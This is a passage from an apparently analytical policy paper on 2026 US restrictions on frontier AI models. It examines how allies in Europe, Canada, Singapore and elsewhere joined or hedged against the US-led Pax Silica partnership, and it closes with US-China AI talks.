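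On the same day, OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. About 20 companies, each approved by the government, got access at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI argued that this process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users who needed them, including "global partners".

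The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on the release of future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after more government tests. A White House official told Axios that companies did not need permission to release models and that the tests were voluntary (*Scoop*, 2026).

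The two episodes illustrate two ways a foreign government can lose access. The order to Anthropic was legally binding. The limits on GPT-5.6 came from a request that OpenAI could in theory have refused, though it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. No treaty or contract with a partner would easily prevent restrictions that follow such a request, since the company would formally be making its own decision.

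The practical damage was small, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and few foreign organisations could have come to depend on it. Britain, by contrast, waited twelve years after 1946 for the United States to share nuclear secrets again. Commercial pressure probably helped shorten the suspension, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and the order had cut off both its American and its foreign customers. A future order might last longer if the company could identify foreign customers and keep serving American ones.

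### What allies said

European politicians from opposing parties reacted similarly. In *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, Shamir (2026) lists the French centrist Gabriel Attal, the French nationalist Jordan Bardella and the Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders among those who called for Europe to control its own AI. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, called the order a clear case of a "kill switch". *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, described the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal.

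The Commission responded more mildly, saying that American controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). It also began to assess what the controls meant for users in the EU. In Canada, Aidan Gomez, a founder of the AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call" (Rieger, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, 2026). Cohere stood to benefit because it sells AI to governments and companies that want an alternative to American suppliers.

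IAPP's analysis rejects the term "kill switch" and treats the order as a badly governed response to a security problem, with no sign that the United States meant to coerce Europe. That seems right about the motive, but governments also plan around capability, and the order showed that American officials could end foreign access to a model in one evening. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Fortune (2026) that people had always known about this dependence "but never really felt" it.

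The earlier insurance example shows why one short suspension could matter. In that example, a second supplier costs $6 billion and saves $60 billion if access is lost, so it is worth paying for if the chance of losing access is above 10 percent. Before June, a finance minister could reasonably have put the chance lower than that. It would be harder to do so now, although the example assumes a loss of $100 billion, far more than anybody suffered in June.

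### Partners sign anyway

The Commission, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands signed up to Pax Silica in late June, less than two weeks after the order and while it was still in force. This is weaker evidence than it seems that partners side with the leader even when it treats them badly, because EU ambassadors had already agreed on 3 June to join and ministers were due to confirm the decision on 8 June. Bertuzzi counted Greece as a member by 1 June. The French objections also came before the suspension.

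Still, the EU could have postponed its signature, as it had postponed the negotiations in March. Apparently no government thought the suspension was worth a public quarrel. They gave up nothing by signing, and they kept a chance to influence what came next. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) even presented the signature as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty.

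The Dutch used the occasion to bargain. Their trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, came to Washington to join Pax Silica and to raise concerns about the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would press allies to adopt tighter American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China. ASML, a Dutch company, makes such equipment, so the Dutch had more at stake in the bill than in the Pax Silica declaration. *EU Policy Brief* (2026), from the chip industry association SEMI Europe, calls the German and Dutch signatures a clear sign of alignment with the United States. It also notes that Germany signed while facing an American trade investigation into the prices it pays for medicines.

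The June summit produced a second text, on "AI opportunity", which 35 countries signed. Its signatories favour growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). When The National asked the State Department how this fitted with the restrictions on Anthropic, a representative said that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", and that Pax Silica was built on that understanding (*US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). On this reading, partners had joined an arrangement in which the United States could cut off access whenever it saw a danger.

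The European decision drew much comment in China. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Ding Chun of Fudan University, who warned that Europe might have to buy more American technology and obey American rules outside the United States. Ding also argued that the United States doesn't treat its allies as equals. His argument is close to the French one, though China has an interest in dividing Europe and the United States.

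### The November upgrade

The United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact at a meeting in November. Shortly beforehand, EU governments objected to vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and possible effects on their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Using that word could make it unclear which systems the text covered, because the Trump administration has used "super intelligence" for all AI since September, whereas EU law regulates "artificial intelligence".

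Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration sets up five working groups, on subjects such as supply chain security and the adoption of AI in important industries, and contains shared definitions of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. These definitions could later help members coordinate export controls, but the declaration creates no legal obligations, tariffs or trade bans.

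This is a better test of loyalty than the June signatures because the nine partners agreed to it five months after the suspension, when they knew the United States could withdraw access. Balance-of-threat theory explains most of their decisions well. Japan, India, South Korea and Australia worry about China, and Iran had attacked both Israel and the Gulf states. Britain fits the theory less well because it fears Russia most, but it relies on the United States for intelligence and parts of its nuclear force.

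Neither the Commission nor any EU member signed. The theory can account for this too, because China is far from Europe, but it doesn't explain why Finland and Sweden, which fear Russia and depend on American help against it, didn't sign. A better explanation may be that the EU had a stake in its own rules and so, in Schweller's terms, had more to defend than Qatar did.

The ten signatories were also the first ten countries to sign the original declaration. None of the later members, which include the Philippines, Argentina and Kazakhstan as well as the Europeans, signed in November. Some may have needed more time, or the United States may have wanted to begin with a small group. The missing European signatures are therefore only partial evidence of European resistance, although the objections Euronews reported are real.

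### Second options in Europe, Canada and Singapore

The EU's most concrete alternative is its plan for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running advanced models. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four or five of them, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Five would hold about half a million chips, roughly a sixth of what Leicht thinks a shared frontier model would need. Because the chips would come mostly from American designers, the gigafactories would protect Europe better from a suspension of American models than from a halt in chip sales.

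Semafor reported that the suspension in June united European leaders in calling for European frontier models. Fortune described a proposal for the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Three of those four countries had founded Pax Silica, so they would have been protecting themselves against the United States, the leader of their own partnership. Neither idea has yet produced a project as large as the American ones.

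Canada had already begun to look for alternatives. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Canada was working on AI with other democracies so that it would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers", the latter being the giant American cloud companies. In February, Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers. Germany joined Pax Silica in June. The two choices are compatible because a country can buy American chips while preparing for a time when it can't.

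Chinese open-weight models are the cheapest alternative to American AI. In November 2025, AI Singapore, a government-funded national programme, announced that it would base the latest version of its language model for Southeast Asia on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It had previously used American and other models. Singapore helped to found Pax Silica a few weeks later. The programme had a good technical reason to choose Qwen, which handled Asian languages well, so the choice is weak evidence of how Singapore views American power. But it gives Singapore a working model that nobody abroad can switch off.

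Most of these measures came before the suspension, as did the European decision to join Pax Silica. American tariffs and the dispute over Greenland had already given allies reason to look for alternatives. So far the June suspension seems to have strengthened the political argument for hedging more than it has increased spending. But six months is a short time for public budgets to change, and a data centre that a government approved in response would still be under construction.

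### China's rival organisation

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, with its headquarters planned for the same city. China has presented it as open to all countries and promised to share its own experience and products, especially with poorer ones. The American offer is limited to countries that the United States regards as trusted.

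Singapore and Kazakhstan belong to both WAICO and Pax Silica, a clear case of hedging. The United States has tolerated this, which suggests that Pax Silica is not yet an exclusive bloc. Its founding declaration discourages members from using data centres and networks under Chinese control but doesn't forbid them to discuss AI with China. If the working groups set up in November lead to binding export controls, countries may find it harder to belong to both.

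WAICO gives its members little direct protection against a cut-off. China's more valuable offer is its open-weight models, which it cannot take back, though it could stop publishing new ones. A country that relied on them would then be left with an old model while frontier models improved. This would matter most in cybersecurity, where Chinese models already trail.

### How the acts score

In the table, an act counts as joining if it ties a country more closely to the United States, and as hedging if it preserves an alternative. Under Brooks and Wohlforth's standard, it counts as balancing against the United States only if the country would not have done it without wanting to check American power.

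| Act | Score | What backs it |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures of the first Pax Silica declaration | Joining | A declaration |
| EU plan to buy $40 billion worth of American AI chips | Joining | Money, if companies place the orders |
| French delay in March 2026 | Hedging, with a possible element of balancing | A vote that held up negotiations for about two months |
| EU Technological Sovereignty Package | Hedging | Proposed laws |
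| EU gigafactories | Hedging | Public and private money |
| Canadian and German technology alliance | Hedging | A declaration |
| Singapore's use of Qwen | Hedging in effect, though perhaps not in intent | A working model |
| Membership of both WAICO and Pax Silica | Hedging | Membership of two organisations |
| San Francisco Declaration | Joining | A declaration and five working groups |
| European objections in November | Hedging | A refusal to sign so far |

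No act by an American partner clearly meets the standard for balancing. France comes closest, but it wanted clearer terms and let the EU join once the Commission had obtained them. WAICO is easier to classify as balancing because China is building an institution that competes with an American one.

For several countries, joining the United States is also a way to balance against China. This was probably a motive for Japan both times it signed but probably not for Paraguay, although each signature counts the same in an American list of members.

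Partners have joined the United States mostly by signing declarations, which a government can sign for many reasons and easily abandon. Their hedging more often involves money or proposed laws. That doesn't prove that they are more serious about hedging, because their largest ties to the United States lie outside these agreements, in chip purchases, cloud contracts and military protection. American influence is therefore weaker than the signatures alone would suggest, but stronger than the new European projects alone would suggest.

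### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China might need partners less if they reached agreements with each other. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, AI should remain "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

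These are also declarations, and they are weaker than Pax Silica's because the two sides have not published a common text. But partners have reason to watch them. In the bargaining model used earlier, an ally and the United States each started with a fallback of 30 and received 50. An understanding with China could raise the American fallback to 40, because the United States would need less help against a rival, and lower the ally's to 20, because China would offer less to win the ally over. The ally would then receive 40 and the United States 60.

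The United States and China could also agree to keep the most dangerous models away from everyone else. Each fears that terrorists or criminals will get them, and each would gain if fewer states had them. In the 1960s, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and several American allies resented it. A similar agreement on AI would make a suspension like that of June 2026 harder to work around, because a country that lost access to American models could no longer count on getting Chinese ones.

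Such an agreement looks distant. The United States and China still compete for customers and restrict each other's access to technology, and Pax Silica exists largely to reduce dependence on China. Partners would also gain if the talks lowered the risk of war or of an AI accident. Japan or Germany could therefore reasonably welcome the talks and still try to settle its own terms with the United States before the talks go much further.
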